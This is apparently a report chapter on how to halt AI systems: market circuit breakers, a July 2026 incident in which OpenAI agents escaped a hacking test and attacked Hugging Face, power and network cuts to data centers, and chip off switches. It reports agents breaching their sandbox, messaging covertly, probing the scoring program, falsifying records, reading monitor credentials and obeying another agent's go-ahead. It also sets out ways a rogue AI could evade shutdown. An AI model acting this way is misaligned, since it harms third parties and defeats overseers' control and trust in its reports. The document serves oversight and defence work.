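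*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains this "magnet effect" with a mathematical model. Investors cannot sell during a halt, however bad the news, so holding shares when one begins is risky. As the threshold approaches, more investors try to sell first, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the threshold closer. E-Mini trading data from 2013 to 2020 fit the model's prediction that volatility rises at an increasing rate as the market nears a halt. In the model, halts can leave investors better or worse off overall.

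The MWCB Working Group rejects the magnet effect for the American thresholds of 7 and 13 percent. It argues, in effect, that if the 13 percent threshold had attracted the market, prices would have fallen that far after the 7 percent halts. On the four days in March 2020 when trading halted, the market fell at most 8.0, 9.6, 12.2 and 9.8 percent. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, adds that traders tended to hold back just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds higher volatility immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen furthest, and concludes that the halts helped on balance.

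The exchanges run these halts and have an interest in defending them. Three of the four also came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for anyone to sell in anticipation. The market slid toward the threshold over a couple of hours only on March 18. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, sees no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning before the March halts. Chen tells Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the market would probably have been fine without them.

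The American and Chinese results can be reconciled by the length of the halts. Missing 15 minutes of trading is a nuisance, but traders have good reason to sell immediately when a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day. The MWCB Working Group draws no conclusion about the 20 percent threshold, the only American one that closes the market for the day, because the market has never come close to it. People who rely on an AI system might likewise rush through as much work as possible before a long halt that they could see coming.

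A market without planned halts can still stop working in a crisis. The official inquiry into the 1987 crash, quoted by the MWCB Working Group, warned that the alternative to planned halts was "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure." The Flash Crash bears this out, since firms that halted separately left the market open with hardly anyone trading.

A different trigger may reduce the rush to sell. Chen recommends wider thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile, and wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also uses a model, and finds that the magnet effect is weaker when the trigger is volatility rather than a particular price. The five-second pause in Chicago had some of these advantages because it responded to a sudden cascade in one market, so traders had no fixed daily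 threshold to sell ahead of. It was also too short for anyone to fear being trapped by it.

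## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and OpenAI did not find out for nine days. The agents had escaped the test environment for ExploitGym, an internal test that measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI realized on July 20 that they were its own.

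### The agents and what they wanted

The most independent evidence about the agents comes from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let three of their researchers work in its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

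Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026) attributes about 5 percent of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI ran both models without many of its usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues instead found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the program would check how they had obtained them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

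Many of the agents were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, which would remove one reason to halt them.

Some agents refused to take part. Another paused because it suspected the attack was unauthorized, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent that accepts a go-ahead from any source cannot be relied on to wait for a person's decision.

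### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. CrowdStrike, a security company working for OpenAI, helped validate the main findings, but METR and Redwood did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response because their agreement with OpenAI excluded both.

| Date | Signal | Response |
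|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response do not learn how significant this is |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports scanning of the internal network | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Agents overload a shared software service, which fails, and staff find that they have taken control of it | Staff take the service offline and rebuild it; tests resume on July 7 |
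| July 16–17 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool reports unusual use of internal accounts | Staff begin stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

On June 27, staff detected the scanning and correctly traced it to the test, but then made the wrong decision. The explanation may have reassured them, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. The operators at La Porte had likewise blamed their pressure alarms on a familiar cause.

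On July 5, staff halted the damaged service. They treated the incident as a fault in that service rather than a reason to keep the agents stopped, and they fixed the weakness they had found and restarted the tests within two days. By July 8, agents had found another weakness and were back on the internet. Knight had made a similar mistake after its trading error of 2011.

### A halt by the target

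Hugging Face also had warnings from several of its security tools during the attack, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, nobody raised the priority of these alerts, so staff did not see how they were connected. SANS, a security training organization, adds that each of the early probes was too minor to escalate.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company eventually caught the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort security warnings and look for connections between them. Staff closed the routes the agents had used, revoked credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and cut off network access. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

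The halt came late, on July 13. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, beginning on July 9, and about 94 percent of them came before the day of the halt. The agents took 7,677 actions on July 11 and only 1,130 on July 13. Hugging Face may not have caused all of this decline, because many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.

Hugging Face also had no access to the model, the agent programs or the servers they ran on. It could close its own systems to the agents without knowing who was attacking, but it could not stop them from working elsewhere. Other possible targets remained exposed until someone found the source. From July 13 to 19, agents in OpenAI's tests turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers.

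When Hugging Face's investigators submitted the attack logs to leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. Anyone who may need to halt an AI system quickly should check beforehand that their tools will work on real evidence of an attack.

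### When OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials to interfere with the tool. But a monitoring tool that the monitored system can reach has the same weakness as the safety controllers in the Saudi petrochemical plant.

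The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as when OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

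Accounts of the incident use "four days" for different periods. The actions Hugging Face reconstructed run from 2:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, according to the company's summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is about four and a half days, and the agents spent roughly the last two and a half inside Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) places both periods before the attack, but they include it.

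OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own agents were behind the intrusion, seven days after the halt on July 13 and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Perez writes that OpenAI traced it "four days later," which fits a count from the disclosure. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* gives five days because it counts from the disclosure to OpenAI's announcement.

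### What a halt by the developer required

OpenAI controlled the model, the agent programs and most of the servers, so it could have stopped the attack much more thoroughly than Hugging Face could, but it first had to notice what the agents were doing. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its detection of such behavior, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle unfamiliar behavior.

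Staff also needed a way to find everything that had to stop. They took hours to halt the test runs and days to halt the model. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked away the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference for the research model and others derived from it. It then found another, little-used version from the same family and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt every run of a given test, agent type or kind of work across the company.

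What the agents had made also remained after the runs ended. On July 19, agents using a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. Staff spent the first hours of July 20 removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabling 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. If a developer restarts a system before this kind of cleanup, the next agent may be able to use what earlier agents left behind.

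### Thirty minutes to check an alert

OpenAI wrote to Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui on September 2, when a kill-switch bill was already before Congress. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that the company did not provide the logs of the July incident. OpenAI eventually wants severe misbehavior to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

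For now, people decide whether to pause an activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, even if they cannot prove that something is wrong. Drivers on the Metropolitan Railway followed the same principle when they treated silence after a detonator as a danger signal. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

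Under this rule, if the alert on July 19 had reached staff immediately, they would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. Even if the page had taken another 30 minutes to arrive, the longest delay OpenAI is aiming for, the pause would still have come in time.

But 30 minutes would have been too long on July 11. The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 4:38 that morning, and by 5:04 they were sharing working credentials for its systems with one another. Staff alerted at 4:38 would still have been checking at 5:04, but an alert the day before would have given them plenty of time. Earlier detection would therefore have helped more than a shorter window, although an automatic halt would have helped in both cases.

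False alarms are the main argument against automatic halts. Suppose OpenAI runs 30,000 agents in a test and its monitor wrongly flags one harmless agent in a thousand (both figures are invented). Checking each of the 30 false alarms for half an hour would take 15 hours of staff time. Automatically suspending only those 30 agents would disrupt the test very little, but halting the whole test 30 times could make it impossible to finish.

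In July, suspending one agent would have left hundreds of others with everything it had shared. A sensible system might automatically suspend a single agent after one serious alert, and halt the whole test when alerts from several agents point to the same activity. OpenAI says it is building a system with several levels of response, but it hasn't said how it will set those levels. Quick halts are also easier to justify in an internal test than in a hospital or bank, where people may depend on the system from minute to minute.

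Even an internal halt can be disruptive if it lasts. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The pause was a deliberate response to a real danger, but staff who expect an alert to cause weeks of delay may be tempted to dismiss it as a false alarm. Brief suspensions with a clear way to restart would reduce that temptation.

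Automatic halts also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded results in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors and scoring programs read. The two findings are hard to reconcile fully and are a good reason to keep a separate record that the agent cannot reach.

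In its August post, OpenAI said its reasoning monitors must now cover every reinforcement learning run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its newer Astra models, the requirement extends to all inference with tools. Monitoring training is important because agents began leaving one another messages during training in May, two months before the attack.

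## Cutting power or network connections to a data center

OpenAI ended the July incident by stopping runs on servers it controlled. If a developer cannot or will not do that, someone else has to cut the system's power or network connections. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the U.S. could lawfully cut the power quickly enough.

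They address loss of control, in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous system. Misuse and ordinary breakdowns are easier to handle in that there is an owner whom officials can order to act.

### Six rungs

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses in order of escalation, ending with the most costly and least precise. Their list overlaps with Perez's six sites of intervention, but it also shows who would have to act next if a response failed.

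| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the activity | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on hardware the developer does not control |
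| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force other companies to disconnect the facility from networks | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | There are many of them, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers abroad |

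Cutting power or network connections is a last resort, needed only if earlier measures fail. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways they could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or may be unable to. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Such disagreement seems likely, since RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

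The five rungs before the last one may not fail independently, because a capable system could cause several of the failures itself by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. It would then be a common cause, like the residue that clogs two identical sensors in a chemical plant. Colgan and colleagues call a simultaneous failure "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange." If each rung had a one in five chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all five would fail in only about one incident in 3,000. A common cause would make that estimate too low.

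### An agent in a rented data center

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a scenario in which a mid-sized company licenses a frontier model for private use and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The company runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data center, a building where many companies' servers share power, cooling and network connections. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees.

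The first three rungs have now failed. The agent gives the company falsified logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. It has also created new credentials for itself under the company's account, and nobody has a complete list of which ones to revoke. The model's original developer has a contract limiting what the company may build and sell, but no control over the modified agent or the servers it runs on.

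The data center's operator is physically in the best position to cut the power, because its switches sit between the backup generators and the servers. It can probably also switch off one tenant's equipment and leave the others running. But the operator sees only a customer who pays its bills, and it could be sued for wrongly cutting that customer off. If the operator refuses, officials have to go to court, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic route whenever private companies do not act voluntarily.

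The agent could keep breaking into organizations during the delay. A few hundred over several weeks is roughly ten a day, so if investigators needed two days to trace the agent to the building and two more to get a court order, about forty more organizations would be affected. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that the agent might also use those days to copy itself to another site.

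### Finding the hardware and the authority to cut it off

Colgan and colleagues give five reasons an order to cut grid power could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware, backup power on the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

Finding the hardware is hard partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A frontier model that only a few very large sites could have trained could run at many smaller, less visible ones. OpenAI needed several days after its first halts to find another version of its research model running inside the company. An official looking for a copy on someone else's rented servers would have much less information.

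Even when a data center's location is known, the law makes it hard to cut the power. Heatmap News explains that American electricity rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. The federal government has emergency powers over the grid, but it has been using them to keep electricity flowing. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Energy Department has used powers designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. Using such powers to disconnect a customer would be very different, and it is hard to predict how a court would respond.

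In July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to switch to backup generators during a heat wave to free electricity for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The plan worked only because the computers could keep running without the grid.

### Backup power

Data centers are built to survive a power cut. When the grid fails, batteries immediately power the servers until diesel generators start. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, the leading American region for data centers, has had at least three episodes that show how well backup power works.

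A transmission line failure in July 2024 involved about 1.5 gigawatts of demand, according to Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. In the summer of 2025, a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County, and the data centers it served used backup power for several days. In a third episode, a power line went down outside Washington. Data centers drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup within about 30 seconds, and the grid took 11 minutes to settle, according to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*.

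The substation fire is the most relevant to a deliberate shutdown because it lasted so long. In a deliberate shutdown, officials could also stop fuel deliveries, but the generators would run until their tanks were empty. Suppose a site has fuel for 48 hours and the model's weights fill one terabyte (both figures are invented). Sending the weights over a connection of ten gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes, so the agent could send more than 200 copies before the generators stopped.

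Some data centers hardly use the grid, so disconnecting them from the utility would achieve little. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that get most of their power from on-site equipment. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid center in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July 2026, the center ran on diesel.

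A sudden disconnection can also disrupt other customers' electricity. Power stations cannot reduce their output instantly, so when a large user disconnects, the grid briefly has more power than it needs. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when data center demand dropped off the grid. Cutting off one building should be manageable, but a utility ordered to disconnect all the data centers in a region would have to do it in stages, which would give the AI system more time.

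Owens (2026) argues in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* that reliability rules should cover how data centers behave during a disturbance. Such rules are sensible, but they could make a shutdown harder, because a utility is less able to stop what is running inside a data center that can keep running when it loses grid power.

### Closing every network path

Since backup power can keep a system running for hours or days, it makes sense to cut the network first. An agent that cannot reach anything outside the building can do little harm beyond it, and its servers keep running, so investigators can examine its memory and logs. A network cut is therefore closer to a suspension than a power cut is. It still disrupts any other tenants that share the connections.

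The difficulty is that the cut has to be complete. A large data center may have cables from several carriers, a direct link to an internet exchange (a place where networks connect to one another), private lines to other data centers and perhaps a satellite dish. Different companies control these, and each has to receive the order, believe it and carry it out correctly. Suppose there are ten paths and each is closed with a probability of 0.95. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten are closed is

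0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

With twenty paths, the chance of closing them all would be 36 percent. For a 95 percent chance of closing all ten, each company would have to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time.

Assuming independence may be too pessimistic. If all the cables pass through one room and a single technician with an accurate list unplugs them, the chance of closing all ten could approach 95 percent. But the calculation also assumes that somebody knows about all ten. If a tenant has installed an unlisted cellular modem, the cut will fail even if people close every other path.

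How much a missed path matters depends on its speed. At ten megabits a second, sending the one-terabyte model would take more than nine days, compared with 13 minutes at ten gigabits. A cut that leaves only a slow path could therefore keep the weights in the building long enough for someone to shut off the servers. It would do much less to protect the hospitals in the rented data center scenario, because an instruction to a compromised account is only a few thousand bytes long. Someone outside the building should also confirm that no traffic is getting through. Feldgoise and colleagues list verification among the questions anyone issuing a shutdown order must answer, along with who owns the relevant switch and how to contact them.

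### Extreme options for a system that has spread

Cutting power or network connections to one data center does not affect copies of the AI system elsewhere. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice about a system that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics below. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per meter, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and large data centers may be similarly shielded.

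Each detonation would also produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The detonations might damage the power grid more than the servers, and people would need the grid to fight back. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts the option is viable.

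The second option, a global internet shutdown, could be attempted in three ways:

- **Routing.** The largest networks could stop announcing which addresses they can reach, which would make most of the internet unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all of these networks at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organizations, nine of them American, run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Shutting these down is more feasible, but stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
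- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest internet exchanges and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. People would still have to remove every copy, without the internet to coordinate the work. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and much of the equipment that runs critical infrastructure.

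Vermeer thinks the third option, specialized AI, is more likely to work than the others, though highly speculative. Programs he calls digital vermin would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another kind, called hunter/killer AI, would look for the rogue system and delete it. The defenders could run their programs on whole data centers, while the rogue system might be limited to the computers it could take over.

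Digital vermin strong enough to defeat the rogue system might need so much independence that people could lose control of them too. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch, but he treats this as optional because the rogue system might find the switch and use it.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a system that has spread worldwide. All three options could also do serious harm, and the pulse and the internet shutdown almost certainly would. He therefore prioritizes prevention and planning with other countries before a crisis. If people can identify specific targets, he expects narrower measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centers, to be better than a nuclear pulse.

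### Whether pulling the plug can work

Cutting power or connections works only if the system cannot re-establish itself elsewhere before people act. In terms of the time budget for a halt,

*t*_detect + *t*_decide + *t*_execute < *t*_move,

where *t*_move is the time the system needs to get running on other computers. Colgan and colleagues concede that some agents already seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device, and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on a system that moves faster than people can respond.

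An agent program is small enough to move to a laptop, but if it still depends on the same model servers, shutting those down will stop it. To become independent of them, the system must either find another model it can use or copy its model's weights to a place with enough suitable chips.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would probably destroy humanity, and they expect that any attempt to cut its power would come too late. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that such a system would hide its intentions until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might be running in a hostile state's data center, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. They also doubt that companies would switch off a profitable system because of warning signs,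 since companies have explained away such signs before.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players received an unmistakable warning and unplugged all the servers internationally, but took a few months to do it. By then, the AI was hiding on a few computers, and most of the players agreed that it would probably find a way to regain power. The exercise illustrates the time limit, but its outcome rested on the players' judgment about what a superintelligence could do.

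Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, object to treating a superintelligence as nearly omnipotent, since it would still be subject to the limits of physics and computation. These limits restrict running a model much more than storing it. A copy of the weights can survive on a disk in a drawer, but using it takes chips and electricity, and a few stolen computers would run a very large model slowly, if at all. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the system could design smaller and more efficient versions of itself. Much of the disagreement depends on how much ability those versions would keep, and no superintelligence exists to test this on.

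Colgan and colleagues base their case for preparing on less capable systems, so they do not need to settle the question. They are most concerned with a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, when nobody can shut down the software. Officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a threat to civilization, but they would probably follow the law in a case like the rented data center, and the delay could be harmful.

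This is a good reason to prepare, and Yudkowsky and Soares could accept it and still hold that no one should build a superintelligence expecting to be able to unplug it. The agents in the July incident were dangerous, but their developer could still stop them. It is much less clear how long developers will be able to stop new systems.

*Un-unpluggability* emphasizes that how hard a system is to unplug depends on its place in society as well as its capability. If hospitals and utilities come to rely on a system, officials will hesitate to cut its power even when they know where it is running and have the legal authority and a working switch.

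## Off switches built into AI chips

To cut a data center's power, officials have to find the building and get someone to act. They could avoid both if the chips inside ran only with a current license, because the chips would halt by themselves when it expired. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, proposed such an "operating license." The paper was mainly about smuggling. A smuggled AI chip works as well as a legal one, but a license would let the authorities make it useless.

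CNAS wanted every high-performance data center chip to include a security module. This protected component would stop the chip from running unless the chip had up-to-date firmware (its built-in software) and, where the rules required one, a current license key. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the key periodically.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a stop signal. Blocking messages to a licensed chip does not keep it running, because the chip stops when it doesn't receive them.

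A licensed chip therefore stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run, which reverses the usual default. If officials could not agree on whether they had lost control of a system, and so did not renew the permission, the system would halt.

The size of this advantage depends on how the issuer approves renewals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that check in to request extensions, which the issuer could grant automatically in normal conditions and refuse when the risk is high. But if a program approves every request, the chips keep running until somebody notices the danger and changes the program's instructions. To get the full benefit, the issuer would have to require new evidence of safety at each renewal, which may be practical once a month but hardly once an hour.

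### Inside the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a circuit-level design. Each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the chip's owner passes this to the issuer.
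3. If the issuer approves, it signs a license for that nonce with a private key and sends the license back.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it performs. At zero, it stops performing them.

The block checks license signatures with a public key built into the circuit. This key cannot produce signatures, so the chip contains no secret that its owner could use to forge licenses. Each license also matches a single nonce, so old licenses cannot be reused.

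Each block controls a simple function the chip needs to work, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks 40,000 is barely enough once designers add protection against physical attack. Even at 200,000 transistors per block, the blocks would use 2.5 percent of the chip's transistors.

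The allowance measures work instead of time. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes an earlier design that needs only new firmware. Its example license is for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about six days at two billion cycles a second. A "24-hour license" therefore means a day's work at full speed, and a chip running more slowly could take longer to use it up.

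The allowance in the security blocks also disappears when the chip loses power, so a data center operator could make a refusal take effect immediately by restarting the servers. But a brief power failure while the issuer was out of service would leave the chips unable to start again.

When its license expires, the chip could shut down or, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests, continue at reduced capacity. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which unlicensed chips drop to 1 percent of their performance. That might let a hospital keep a basic service going, but 10,000 chips at 1 percent can do as much work as 100 at full speed, which may be enough to keep a dangerous system running. A complete shutdown is more reliable, but it loses whatever the system has not saved, so it counts as a suspension only if the system saves its state regularly.

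### Choosing the license period

If the issuer refuses to renew a chip's license or has an outage, the chip stops when its current license expires. Longer licenses would therefore help a hospital keep running through an outage, but they would also let a dangerous system run longer after a refusal. With 24-hour licenses, the system could run for up to 24 hours after a refusal, and an outage lasting longer than that would stop every chip.

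An outage shorter than the license period *T* would stop some of the chips. If chips renew only when their licenses run out, and these times are spread evenly, an outage of length *D* will stop a fraction *D*/*T* of them.

| License period | Longest run after a refusal | Average run after a refusal | Chips stopped by a six-hour outage | Renewals a day for a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 100% | 24 million |
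| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 25% | 1 million |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 0.8% | 33,000 |

Renewing licenses early helps chips survive outages, but it also lets them run longer after a refusal. If chips with 24-hour licenses renewed when half the allowance was left, all of them would survive a 12-hour outage, but they would run for an average of 18 hours after a refusal instead of 12.

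An expiring license works better as a backstop than as an emergency stop, because the chips keep running until the current license lapses. The agent in the rented data center scenario was breaking into roughly ten organizations a day. If renewal were refused, it could break into about ten more under a 24-hour license and about 300 more under a 30-day license. A one-hour license would probably limit it to one at most, but an hour is still long enough to send four copies of a one-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection.

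The choice can be put in numbers. Suppose the issuer has to refuse a dangerous system *a* times a year, and each hour that the system keeps running costs *h*. Outages of *D* hours happen *b* times a year, and each hour with every chip stopped costs *c*. An outage stops a fraction *D*/*T* of the chips for an average of *D*/2 hours, so the expected yearly cost, when *T* is at least as long as *D*, is

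*ahT*/2 + *bcD*²/(2*T*).

If *ah* is at least as large as *bc*, the expected cost is lowest when the license period is *T* = *D*√(*ah*/*bc*). As an invented example, suppose there is one 12-hour outage a year (*a* = 1, *D* = 12) and one refusal a century (*b* = 0.01), and a dangerous system costs 25 times as much per hour as stopping every chip (*c* = 25*h*). The best period is then 24 hours, with an expected cost equivalent to stopping every chip for 6 hours a year, compared with about 12 hours for one-hour licenses and 90 for 30-day licenses. If the dangerous system cost more than 100 times as much per hour as stopping every chip, the shortest practical license would be best.

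Nobody knows the real figures, and a catastrophe does not cause damage at a steady hourly rate. The calculation mainly shows that different systems need different license periods. A developer could test a new model on one-hour licenses, because a false halt would only delay the test. A hospital's chips might need one-week licenses, provided the same chips are not also used for such tests.

Petrie (2025) suggests licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communication after an outage. If the network stayed down, they could send nonces and licenses by satellite or carry them on storage devices. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that very frequent renewals would burden operators. The issuer must limit how many unused licenses an owner can hold, because each one extends the time a system can run after the issuer refuses to grant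 more. In Petrie's firmware design, regulators would ask for proof that chips had used their old licenses before granting new ones.

### What exists so far

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. Off switches and hardware licensing fall into the third category, "requires R&D," meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Some of the parts already exist. The H100 checks its firmware at startup and has counters that track its operations, and Intel has used similar licenses to unlock processor features. According to Wired (2024), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security demonstrated in November 2023 how the security module in an Intel processor could restrict the use of an AI model.

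These products show that licensing works under ordinary conditions. CNAS cautions that manufacturers do not typically design them to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. Ansari argues that the protection can be imperfect, but that it should make evasion cost companies more than compliance and ensure that a government tampering with its own chips leaves evidence for inspectors.

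A week after Ansari's study, Forzani's Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), described a working design for a related mechanism. Forzani wrote and verified the circuit description for two graphics processors, a stage before making a physical chip. The switch takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond, to authenticate a command and occupies less than a millionth of the chip's area. A chip could have both this switch and a license that lapses. The switch could act far sooner than a license would lapse because it responds to a stop signal from an outside monitor, but it does nothing if the signal never arrives.

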